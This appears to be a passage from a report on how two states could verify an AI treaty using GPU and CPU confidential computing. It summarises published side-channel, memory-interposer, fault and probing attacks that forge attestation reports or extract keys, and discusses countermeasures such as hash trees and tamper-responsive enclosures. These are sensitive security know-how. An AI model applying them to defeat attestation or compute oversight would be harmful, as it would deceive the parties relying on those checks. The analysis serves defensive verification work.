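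Bugs in the GPU's firmware would be even more serious, because the firmware sets up the protected mode and handles its keys. If the approved version contained a flaw that only A knew about, the attestation report would show nothing wrong, even after A exploited it.

### Learning from delays

Two programs that share a piece of hardware slow each other down, so one can learn about the other by timing its own work. This is a side channel, which does not require a bug in the usual sense. If the programs cooperate, they can use the same effect as a covert channel, with one creating delays in an agreed pattern and the other reading them as bits.

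NVIDIA's GH200 (Grace Hopper) joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU. Counters track how often the GPU uses each page (a small block) of the CPU's memory, and a driver moves busy pages to the GPU's own memory. Operators can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers, and the hardware is supposed to isolate these partitions from each other. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that all the partitions share the counters and the driver.

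An attacker with an unprivileged account in one partition distinguished ten workloads in another partition with 94% accuracy. The attacker also estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Two cooperating programs sent about 8,500 bits per second between partitions, with 1.5% of the bits wrong.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that the attack does not need a shared NVLink. The leakage is coarse, since the attacker learns roughly how long a prompt is and not its contents, but the partitions were meant to prevent even this leakage.

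Giving each customer a whole GPU would close this channel but not all others. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put the attacker and victim on separate GPUs in the same machine. Both GPUs exchanged data with the CPU's memory through the same memory controller. By timing reads of its own data, an unprivileged attacker could infer the length of a language model's answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). For some models, it could also detect when the model refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

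These figures apply only when the attack works, and it failed on about a third of new runs of the victim's program. It also requires a model that keeps sending data to the CPU's memory. A widely used serving system that sent its data in bursts did not leak measurably. Putting the two customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. The experiments used workstation and server cards without stacked memory, but this makes little difference because the delays arise in the host. NVIDIA is not known to have responded publicly.

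Both experiments used ordinary containers or processes rather than CVMs. The GH200 also has an Arm CPU, whereas NVIDIA specifies an Intel or AMD CPU for Hopper's protected mode. Encryption would hide the contents of memory but not access times, so similar channels could well survive. However, Song and colleagues found that the signal grew with the number of different pages the victim used, not just with the amount of data. The staging buffer between the CVM and the GPU might therefore leak less if it is small and reused often.

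*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, reports that researchers have not systematically studied side channels specific to language models inside TEEs. Gu and colleagues did test NVIDIA's protected mode and found readable metadata and timing that revealed information, but they examined the paths between CPU and GPU, not attacks by a neighbouring program.

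The table compares the main experiments, including one on the GPU's load/store unit, the circuit that fetches data for the arithmetic cores. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) used delays in that circuit to recover a complete encryption key.

| Experiment | GPU | Stacked memory | Confidential computing | What attacker and victim shared |
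|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | No | Not available on this GPU | The GPU |
| Lin, Yan and colleagues | RTX A6000 | No | Not available on this GPU | The GPU; the host takeover needed no other customer |
| Lin, Qu and colleagues, ECC on | RTX A6000 | No | Not available on this GPU | The machine; no other customer needed |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Yes | Not used | The GPU, in separate partitions |
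| Song and colleagues | RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 | No | Not used | The machine, but not the GPU |
| Han and Talbot | V100, A100, H100 | Yes | Available only on the H100; no test reported | The GPU, for the covert channel; the key recovery timed the victim's program directly |

### Which state each failure would hurt

Side channels mainly threaten the prover, A, because B might learn a lot about A's model if B's checking software ran on the same machine. The main risk to B is that A could learn any confidential tests B had loaded onto A's hardware.

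A's greatest fear would be losing the weights, and the speed of the channel determines how long copying them would take. Suppose B had code hidden in a program with access to the weights, and a second program that could pick up the signal and send it out of the building. A model of 397 gigabytes contains about 3.2 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 5,000 years at the 20 bits per second that Song and colleagues achieved between GPUs, and about 12 years at the 8,500 bits per second of *PAGE404*. At the 44 million bits per second that Han and Talbot reached between two processes on one H100, it would take about 20 hours.

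So A could tolerate some leakage of its weights if it could keep B's software off the GPU that holds them. But keys are short enough that even the slowest of these channels would leak a 256-bit key in 13 seconds. *When Agents Handle Secrets* also describes Foreshadow, an attack that recovered secret keys from SGX, an earlier Intel TEE, through side effects of the processor running instructions ahead of time. If A could extract a key that signs attestation reports, side channels would be a problem for the verifier as well as for A.

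Bugs and memory disturbances threaten B more directly, because they could make a genuine report misleading. The machine measures its software at start-up. If A then used a bug to change the program in memory, the signed measurements would still describe the approved version. *GPUBreach* demonstrated this kind of change on an unprotected GPU by altering a single instruction. Turning an inference server into a training server would require changing far more than one instruction, but someone who can write anywhere in memory can load a whole program. No published experiment has done this to a GPU in protected mode.

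### Whether separate machines and patches would be enough

A can keep its weights fairly safe from the attacks described here by giving each protected job its own machine and installing patches promptly. Han and Talbot recovered an encryption key by timing the encryption program directly, but their covert channel needed a second program on the same machine, as did the attacks by Nazaraliyev and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. A decides what runs on its machines, so it could refuse to host B's software beside its model, or run B's tests on separate hardware with only a narrow, monitored connection.

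B benefits much less from the same arrangement. Even on a machine with one customer, A's hypervisor still runs, and B has only A's word for what else is running. A Rowhammer attack doesn't require a second customer either. Lin, Qu and colleagues assumed a single-user machine when they took over the host with ECC on.

Patches help B with known software bugs, since attestation lets B reject old versions. But every patch changes the measurements, so the two states would have to review and approve the new version before using it. In the meantime, they would have to either stop the data centre or run software with a known vulnerability. A might find reasons to prolong the review. Hardware flaws are worse because a fix may have to wait for the next generation of chips. NVIDIA published its security notice about GPUThor nearly four months after learning of the flaw, and a state that had found it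 independently could have used it for longer.

It would also be very hard to show that no channel remains. Han and Talbot found new leaks in a circuit that researchers had already attacked several times. They conclude that the circuit's behavior beyond the known channels is "untested, not safe." An H100 has many such circuits. AI tools that find bugs, or prove that code has no bugs of a certain kind, may reduce the problem in software. They would need NVIDIA's source code to do this properly, and a proof about the code would not rule out delays or bit flips in the hardware that runs it.

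A can accept unproven isolation as long as leakage is too slow to make stealing its weights that way worthwhile. It can measure the leakage on its own machines and add a margin. B has no comparable margin, because a single undisclosed bug in the driver or firmware could make what the reports imply false. For B, the protected mode's isolation is a reasonable barrier against an operator with ordinary skills, but nobody has yet tested it publicly against the kind of attacker a treaty would have to assume.

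## Protecting memory from someone who holds the machine

A server's main memory is on modules that plug into slots on the circuit board. State A's engineers can place an interposer between a module and its slot, so that everything the CPU writes to or reads from that module passes through the interposer. This requires no software bug, and giving each job its own machine does not prevent it. Condition 2 is that holding the machine should not give State A access to its memory.

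The CPU encrypts a CVM's memory partly so that an interposer captures only encrypted data. But between September 2025 and September 2026, academic teams published four attacks that got past this encryption, each requiring no more than $1,000 of equipment.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Protected memory can offer three guarantees. Confidentiality means someone who sees the stored data learns nothing about its contents. Integrity means the processor detects if anyone else has changed the data. Freshness means the processor gets back the latest value it wrote, not an older one.

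Against someone with an interposer, current server CPUs from Intel and AMD provide only part of the first guarantee and, in their usual settings, neither of the others. They encrypt each block of memory with a function of this form:

C = E(K, a, P)

Here K is the secret key, a is the block's address, P is the data and C is the encrypted result. The formula has no input that always changes from one write to the next. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, writing the same data to the same address therefore produces the same C until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

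Suppose a program stores a permission in one block and changes it twice. With invented, shortened values for C, the memory module might hold the following:

| Step | The program writes | The module stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ALLOW | 8F21 |
| 2 | DENY | 3C07 |
| 3 | ALLOW | 8F21 |

An observer without the key can see that the program wrote the same thing at steps 1 and 3. If the observer knows from some other source what the program wrote at step 1, the encryption no longer hides step 3. With enough known pairs, the observer can build a dictionary from encrypted values to real ones. This is most dangerous when a secret calculation keeps picking from a small set of values. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, Wilke showed that an observer can learn about the data merely by watching encrypted values for changes.

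Now suppose someone stops the write at step 2 from reaching the module. The module still holds 8F21, which the processor decrypts to ALLOW. The old value is still valid, and nothing in it shows when it was written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

Traffic between a CVM and an H100 avoids both problems because the sender and receiver count their messages. The messages arrive in order, so one count is enough for a whole channel. For memory, the processor would need a separate count for each block, because a program can rewrite any of billions of blocks at any moment.

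Encrypting the data also leaves the addresses visible. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used these addresses to reconstruct a protected program's detailed pattern of memory access (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*).

### The falling cost of an attack

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, notes that earlier work put the cost of equipment for attacks like the one by Lee and colleagues at around $170,000, and that companies relying on TEEs have often dismissed physical attacks as something for well-funded laboratories. The four recent attacks make that dismissal hard to defend. All four assume brief physical access and control of the software outside the TEE, and State A would have both in its own data centre.

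Battering RAM came first, in September 2025. It worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the research took place. The device is active, meaning it changes what the processor gets from memory, and the attack worked because the memory's integrity was not guaranteed. On Intel machines, the researchers could read and write memory belonging to SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, and reach its attestation keys. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges a potential loss of both confidentiality and integrity for CVMs on its processors. Software updates from Intel and AMD had fixed an earlier attack by the same team but did not stop this one.

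WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targeted DDR4 but only recorded encrypted data. It worked because the encryption was deterministic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the team extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. But at the end of October, Chuang and colleagues showed that a passive attack also worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers, again for under $1,000 and with second-hand equipment. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

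In TEE.fail's most damaging result, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestation reports. SGX and TDX both depend on the same small Intel program, which holds this key in encrypted memory. Intel's own checks had rated the attacked machines "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With the key, the researchers could sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents, on any CPU, with no protection running. A verifier who followed Intel's procedure exactly would have accepted these reports.

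A state would need to do this only once, on a spare machine that the other side never sees. Intel could revoke the key if it knew someone had taken it, but A would have no reason to tell anyone. B could insist on reports from a fixed list of CPUs, as some blockchain services have started to do. That works if the listed machines are somewhere safe, but here A would hold all of them.

AMD's processors did somewhat better, in that Chuang and colleagues do not report forging their attestation reports. They did take signing keys from a program inside a CVM on a recent AMD chip, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This would still be a problem for B, because the approved inference program has to sign its log of jobs with some key. If A can copy that key out of the CVM, it can sign whatever log it likes.

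DDRop followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5. DDRop runs at full memory speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues list $159 of parts for each device, not counting labour or development, and say that installing one takes minutes. DDRop blocks writes that the attacker chooses, exploiting the lack of a freshness guarantee, which would ensure that a read returns the latest data written.

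This was enough to read another CVM's memory on Intel TDX. The researchers also switched a victim's CVM into debug mode, which let the hypervisor copy its contents unencrypted, and then restored the original data so that the victim did not detect the change. Each attempt to switch the mode had a 50% chance of success because the attack filled the relevant setting with random-looking data. The processor accepted that data because the memory lacked integrity protection.

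Finally, they started a CVM of their own and replaced the record of what it had loaded with the record of a legitimate program. Intel's firmware then issued a valid attestation report containing the false record. They also interfered with CVMs on AMD processors, but claim to have forged reports only on Intel processors.

| Attack | Memory | Weakness used | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
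| Battering RAM | DDR4 | No integrity | Under €50 | Reading and writing protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Deterministic encryption | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Deterministic encryption | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports at the highest trust level; signing keys from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop | DDR5 | No freshness | $159 in parts | A false measurement in a valid TDX report; access to other CVMs in TDX's default mode |

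Intel offers a stronger TDX setting, cryptographic integrity, on recent Xeon processors. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it would prevent tampering between CVMs that have different keys, so it would have stopped them from reading the victim's memory and switching on debug mode, but not from forging the measurement of their own CVM.

That is a real improvement for a cloud customer, who mainly fears that somebody will break into its CVM. But A runs both the hypervisor and the CVM. It only needs its own CVM, loaded with a training program, to produce a report that names the approved inference program, and the stronger setting still allows this.

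Equipping all 1,250 of A's eight-GPU systems with a DDRop device each would cost about $199,000 in parts, which is trivial next to the cost of the GPUs. Skilled labour would add to that, although the researchers have already developed the device and published their designs.

### How a broken CPU undermines an intact GPU

None of these attacks affected an NVIDIA chip's own defences. They matter to a GPU data centre because B relies on the CPU's report to know which program is sending work to the GPU. If A can forge that report, A can use a genuine H100 in protected mode for a forbidden training run. The GPU does whatever arithmetic the driver in the CVM requests, and its own report would still be accurate.

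Reading the CVM's memory might also be enough, because the CVM must have access to the session keys for the GPU's encrypted channels. Someone who obtained these keys could decrypt the traffic and, if they also controlled the connection, might be able to create commands that pass the GPU's checks. No published experiment has done this to a GPU in protected mode.

Chuang and colleagues found an even simpler way to exploit a forged CPU report. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report borrowed from a GPU in another computer, while running GPU work with no TEE protection.

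The prover could also lose control of its model weights. If A's model ran in a building that both states could enter, the weights would pass through the CVM's memory before reaching the GPU, and B's engineers might read them there.

NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers' encryption to stop interposers on the CPU's memory, but the CPU makers do not promise to stop them.

### Why Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

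Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption provides "limited confidentiality protection" against attackers with physical capabilities, and does not protect integrity or prevent the replay of old data. Intel says it had already set this boundary in a 2021 publication. It therefore did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it said that TEE.fail did not change its view. AMD did not plan any fixes either. It placed Battering RAM outside its published threat model, and did the same for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

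Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for leaving out stronger protection. They sell these processors mainly for guarded data centres, where the usual restraints on staff and operators make it risky to attach a device to a server. Stronger protection would slow every customer's machine and use some of its memory, to counter a threat that most customers already address by choosing a provider they trust. Chuang and colleagues accept that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but object that many people use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

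Schneier on Security is more critical, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to handle. De Meulemeester and colleagues likewise note that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They mention dishonest technicians, devices planted while a server is in transit, and governments that compel access.

For a treaty, it hardly matters who is right in this argument. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation report to understand how the machine that produced it is physically protected. Here the guards and cameras belong to A, so B can't count on them to stop A from tampering. Some users have responded to TEE.fail by demanding proof that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, but proof of location would only confirm to B that A has the machine. A sealed enclosure around the server might help if A could not open it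 without B finding out.

So condition 2 currently fails for Intel's server CPUs, and in the worst way for the verifier, because A can produce false reports that pass every check. For AMD's CPUs, the evidence of forged reports on current memory is weaker, but A could still steal keys from inside a CVM, and AMD does not promise to prevent this.

### Counters, hash trees and their price

Cryptographers know how to provide all three guarantees. The processor keeps a counter n for each block of memory and increases it at every write. It then includes the counter in the encryption and stores a tag T, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key:

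C = E(K, a, n, P)

T = MAC(K′, a, n, C)

Here K′ is a second secret key. Writing ALLOW twice now gives two different values of C because n changes between writes, so an observer can no longer build a dictionary. If someone alters C, the tag does not match. Restoring an old C with its old tag also fails, because the processor computes the tag with the current counter.

This works only if the attacker can't also bring back the old counter. A processor has no room for billions of counters on the chip, so it must keep most of them in the same exposed memory. The usual answer is a hash tree. The processor hashes the counters in small groups, hashes those hashes in groups, and continues until a single value remains, which it keeps on the chip:

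h = H(n₁ ‖ n₂ ‖ … ‖ n₈)

Restoring any old counter changes every hash above it, so the top hash no longer matches the value stored inside the processor. An attacker would have to alter the inside of the processor to hide the mismatch.

Intel's earlier SGX, made for personal computers, had this kind of protection. *TEE Anchor* notes that this version resisted deterministic-encryption attacks because its encryption varied with every write, and that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. When Intel moved SGX to servers, it gave up integrity and replay protection to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues.

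Protecting a larger memory takes more storage and more levels of checking. As a rough estimate, if each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag, these take up a quarter as much space as the data, before adding the tree. That is 128 megabytes for 512 megabytes of data, but about 250 gigabytes for a terabyte. If each hash covers eight values below it, the tree has 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. A processor can skip many of the checks by keeping recently used parts of the tree on the chip. This helps less when a program ranges over a terabyte, and the processor must make extra memory accesses whenever the part it needs is not on the chip.

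These figures do not translate directly into a slowdown, and better designs could reduce them. Public accounts of the attacks offer few alternative figures. TechRadar reports that integrity and freshness checks are harder to scale to large memories but does not say how much overhead they would add, and Intel's and AMD's statements give no figure either. Chuang and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

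Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the encryption on existing CPUs, so a fix requires new chips. Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a server CPU that restores freshness to all of its memory. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. NVIDIA's Rubin racks use NVIDIA's own CPUs, which these experiments did not cover. B would have to find out whether those CPUs' memory encryption includes counters and a tree before assuming they are safer.

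Two states might accept a slowdown that cloud customers would not. An inference server does most of its arithmetic on the GPU, so slower CPU memory would not necessarily slow the whole job proportionally. A chip maker could also use a tree to protect only a small region of memory that holds the attestation keys and the records of what each CVM loaded. That might have stopped both the theft of Intel's key in TEE.fail and the false measurement in DDRop.

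An experiment by Chuang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that fully protecting only the attestation keys would be enough. They left Intel's attestation keys alone and took a blockchain service's private key from the protected program's memory, which gave them access to the master key for the whole network. In A's data centre, the equivalent target would be the inference program's keys and instructions, so these would need full protection too.

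Even a complete hash tree would not hide the memory addresses that Lee and colleagues observed. This is a smaller problem for B, because seeing the pattern of memory access does not by itself let A forge anything. A could still learn something from it about confidential tests that B had loaded onto A's machine.

### The GPU's own memory

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, so only the chip's package protects the weights there from someone with tools.

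It is unclear whether Blackwell and Rubin GPUs encrypt their stacked memory. Their encrypted connections protect data moving between chips, but the receiving chip may still store that data unencrypted. Without a clear statement from NVIDIA or an outside test, B should assume that these GPUs also leave stacked memory unencrypted.

Packaging does protect stacked memory to some extent. The attacks on CPU memory are cheap largely because memory modules are removable and follow a public standard, so a small board can fit between the module and its slot. Stacked memory has no slot and lies next to the processor under the same cover. Each stack has over a thousand data lines, packed far more densely than those on a memory module. An attacker would have to open the package and reach these lines without breaking them, while keeping the GPU in working order.

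If it succeeded, however, the intruder could read the weights as they passed, without having to defeat encryption or build a dictionary. The GPU would also have no keyed tag for detecting deliberate changes. Its error-correcting code is designed for accidental errors and uses no secret, so someone who can write to the memory can also write matching check bits.

Researchers take attacks inside a package seriously. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) survey the risks for chips that sit side by side on a shared silicon base. (Engineers also call this base an interposer, but it is a normal part of the product.) The risks include snooping on the connections between chips, sending false messages, and intercepting traffic between them. They propose building monitors into the base to check every memory access, so that the system would not have to trust each chip.

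The survey does not show that anyone can get at the memory of a finished H100. Much of the danger it covers comes from a hostile component that is already in the package when it leaves the factory. Packaging can keep outsiders away from the wiring, but it does not protect against whoever assembled the package.

Past attacks on CPU memory are a reason to be cautious about the packaging argument. An attack estimated to cost $170,000 turned out to cost less than $1,000 when researchers tried it with second-hand equipment. Gu and colleagues think a comparable attack on a GPU's stacked memory would probably destroy the chip, but this is expert judgement, since nobody has published an attempt. Still, the physical barrier is much greater for stacked memory, and a similar fall in cost seems unlikely.

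State A already has the weights, so reading the GPU's memory would give it little except B's confidential tests. To deceive B, A would have to change the program or data in that memory while the GPU was running, which is harder than reading it. B would benefit from reading alone, because a single working GPU in a shared building could be enough to give it the whole model. A may therefore care more than B about whether the next generation encrypts its stacked memory.

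A currently has little reason to open a GPU package, because A can use a $159 device on the CPU's memory to produce a false report without damaging anything. If CPU makers restored freshness protection and fixed the deterministic encryption, the unencrypted memory inside the GPU would become a more attractive target, and its security would depend on how well the package resists being opened.

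## Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response

Condition 3 requires any attempt by State A to open the machine or the chip to either fail or leave a trace that State B can find. Tamper resistance is how well a device withstands physical attempts to read or change it. Tamper evidence means that such an attempt leaves a trace for an inspector. Tamper response is the device's automatic reaction to an attempt, such as erasing secret keys.

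Suppose A takes a GPU out of its data centre and spends six weeks opening the package. A then copies the chip's secret key and rebuilds the package so well that B's inspector notices nothing. The GPU had a good deal of tamper resistance, since opening it took six weeks. But its tamper evidence failed, and that matters more, because A can use the key for as long as B trusts it. A working tamper response would have erased the key before A could read it.

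B might still have caught A by noticing that the GPU was missing. Tamper resistance mainly delays an attacker, so its value to B depends on how often B checks. A prover whose model runs in a building that both states can enter needs tamper response. Tamper evidence helps that prover little, because finding a broken seal doesn't bring back stolen weights.

One weakness of tamper response is that a GPU that has erased its keys looks much like one that has broken down. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each accelerator frequently send a signal that all is well, and that somebody investigate any that stop signalling.

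### Getting into a chip

A processor works correctly only within a certain range of voltage, clock speed and temperature. In a fault attack, the attacker briefly pushes it outside that range so that it makes a useful mistake, such as accepting firmware with an invalid signature. The attacker can then run software that secure boot should have blocked.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues attacked the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside AMD's server CPUs that manages SEV and serves as its root of trust. By disturbing the voltage, they ran their own firmware on it in all three generations of CPU that supported SEV at the time. This let them decrypt a CVM's memory. They also extracted the keys behind the CPU's attestation reports, and could derive valid keys for any firmware version.

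The attack used inexpensive equipment and did not require opening the chip's package. AMD could not repair the affected CPUs with a firmware update, because the fault was in start-up code permanently fixed in the chip. As with TEE.fail, A could take the keys from a spare CPU and forge reports with them, so a seal on the declared machines would not reveal the attack.

The experiment does not show that newer AMD CPUs or NVIDIA's GPUs have the same weakness. Designers can add voltage sensors or make the chip repeat important checks and compare the results. But owners keep trying to get around the limits on their own hardware. In 2026, they removed the performance limits NVIDIA had placed on a cryptocurrency mining card.

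Other attacks go through the package. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, describes decades of such attacks on bank and satellite TV cards. In electrical probing, the attacker touches fine needles to the chip's wires and records the signals. In optical probing, the attacker shines a laser on the circuit to reveal the state of individual transistors or make them switch. Infrared light passes through silicon, so this can work from the back of the chip, where no metal wiring blocks it.

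In circuit editing, the attacker changes the chip itself. A focused ion beam can cut a wire or add a new one with a precision of tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Many university laboratories have the equipment, and Anderson estimates that it rents for about $100 an hour.

| Method | What it can defeat | Equipment | Time and spare chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock faults | Secure boot, and then the secrecy of keys | Inexpensive electronics | Many repeated attempts; the chip usually survives |
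| Electrical probing | Secrecy of keys and data in use | Microscope and probing station, available second-hand | Opening the package may ruin the chip, so the attacker needs spares to practise on |
| Optical probing | Secrecy of stored data; correct execution | Laser, microscope and tools for thinning the chip | Spares to practise on and to find the right place to aim |
| Circuit editing | Protective wiring and disabled functions | Focused ion beam | Skilled work on every chip, and spares for mapping the circuit |

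Advanced chips are harder targets than bank cards. Anderson reports that a laser spot is about a thousand nanometres wide and that researchers have caused useful faults in chips with features as small as 28 nanometres. Most bank cards in 2019 had features of about 90 nanometres. The H100's features are much smaller than both, so a laser spot would cover many more transistors at once.

A chip's size also offers some protection, because larger chips cost more to map. Reverse-engineering firms in China charged about 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical card with 100,000 gates. An H100 has 80 billion transistors (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At four transistors per gate, mapping the whole chip at that rate would cost $6 billion. But A can skip the arithmetic cores and map only the part that holds the keys and checks the firmware, once for each chip design.

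Each GPU has its own key, so A would have to repeat at least some of the extraction work on every chip whose key it wanted. The cost per chip therefore matters more to B than whether a laboratory can extract a key at all. There is no public estimate of this cost for an H100.

### How a bank's coprocessor protects its keys

Banks have long had a smaller version of B's problem. The keys that protect customers' PINs have to be in a computer that bank staff can touch, and some staff may be dishonest. Banks therefore keep the keys in a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a protective case that does the cryptography itself and never releases the keys.

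In early models, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. Attackers responded by cutting through the case, so makers added light and tilt sensors. According to Anderson, the maintenance engineer was then the most difficult opponent, able to disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Makers moved the battery and other serviceable parts away from the sensitive core, and set the core in hard, opaque resin. A patient attacker could scrape the resin away, so IBM put sensing wires in it.

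The IBM 4758, the leading commercial coprocessor of the early 2000s, combined several of these defences. Aluminium shielding surrounded the electronics and blocked radio signals that might reveal the keys. A plastic sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounded the shielding, with a chemically similar plastic on top. Someone cutting inwards would have trouble seeing the conductors, and breaking one would make the device erase its keys.

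Erasing keys is difficult because memory can retain data after it loses power. After a device had stored the same keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values when the power came back on, which was enough to recover the keys. Below about −20°C, memory can keep its contents for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for minutes. An attacker could freeze the device, cut the power and remove the memory before the keys faded. The better coprocessors therefore have temperature and radiation alarms.

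Those alarms cause trouble for honest owners because ordinary shipping can set them off. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, and Anderson recalls buying modules on eBay that were dead on arrival.

He and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758 and never found a way through its physical defences. But they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could send the banking software a series of permitted commands that made it leak PINs or keys. An intact enclosure doesn't protect secrets that can be extracted through the software inside, and an AI inference program is much larger than a program for handling PINs.

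The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the highest of four levels in FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019 and takes most of its content from an international standard. Its physical requirements are roughly as follows:

| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
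| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, erasure of keys, and protection against abnormal voltage, temperature and induced faults |

The levels are very unevenly spaced. Anderson writes that experts could often attack level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial level between 3 and 4. A treaty that required only "certified" hardware could therefore allow very weak protection.

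Petrie and Aarne count four devices with a level 4 certificate, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them. That is encouraging, but the makers publish little about their defences, and an intelligence service that had broken one would be unlikely to announce it.

### Making a key out of the enclosure

A coprocessor like the 4758 needs a battery for as long as it holds keys, even in storage. A physically unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for a battery. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips or enclosures, and a PUF turns these differences into a key. In one common type, the circuit reads the random pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a block of memory when the power comes on. The device recreates the key each time it is needed, so the key isn't stored while the power is off.

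Two readings of the same device are never quite identical, so the circuit has to correct errors. A standard method starts at the factory with a first reading w and a random codeword c from an error-correcting code. The device stores only the helper value s:

s = w ⊕ c

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Later the device takes a new reading w′ and computes:

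w′ ⊕ s = c ⊕ (w ⊕ w′)

The result is the original codeword c with an error wherever the two readings differ. If they differ in no more than t bits, the device can correct the errors to recover c, then hash c to make its key. If they differ in many more bits, the device can no longer recover the key.

An engineer can apply this to a whole enclosure by measuring the electrical properties of a conducting mesh in its walls. Drilling through the wall changes the reading by more than t bits, so the device can no longer decrypt its data or sign reports. But heat and age also change the reading. If t is too small, a hot day disables an honest owner's device. If t is too large, a careful intruder can make a small hole without exceeding it.

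Petrie and Aarne point out that recreating a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) may take seconds, whereas active sensors can react in milliseconds, so a PUF may be too slow on its own. The key also travels along wires inside the chip whenever the device uses it, and an attacker with a probe could read it there. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

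Some PUFs are meant to answer many different challenges, each with its own response. An attacker who collects enough of these challenge-response pairs can train a model to predict the rest. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) warns that advances in machine learning are helping attackers imitate increasingly complex designs. Such attacks are less of a threat to a PUF that produces a single internal key and never reveals it.

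PUFs could also help check the wiring inside a package. MITRE's patent *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) describes a method in which one chip prompts another to send a signal through their shared base, then derives a signature from the signal's characteristics. Inserting a probe or replacing a chip might change the signature. The method could eventually protect the connections to a GPU's stacked memory, but a patent is not evidence that it works on a GPU.

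### Why an accelerator is harder to seal

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) identifies three differences between a coprocessor and a GPU. A GPU gives off much more heat, its connections are more extensive or delicate, and its high temperatures may upset the sensors' calibration.

A protective layer between the chip and its cooler has to let the heat through. The temperature difference across the layer is:

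ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

P is the power, L the thickness of the layer, k how well the material conducts heat, and A the area. For a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres covered by two centimetres of copper, Petrie and colleagues calculated a temperature difference of about 42°C, which an operator could tolerate. At 1,200 watts, which Petrie and Aarne give for a B200, the same layer and area would produce a difference of about 73°C, although a B200 spreads its heat over two pieces of silicon.

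The 4758's sensing sheet was plastic. If a similar layer on a GPU were polyurethane with a conductivity of 0.25 watts per metre per degree, it would conduct heat about 1,600 times less well than copper. A layer a tenth of a millimetre thick would make the 700-watt chip about 340°C hotter, which would destroy it. So nobody can simply wrap a GPU the way IBM wrapped its coprocessor.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure, but then air or liquid has to cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside that passes heat to a second loop at the boundary. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, along with a radio sensor that checks the foam's shape. Both ideas are plausible, but they need detailed designs and tests.

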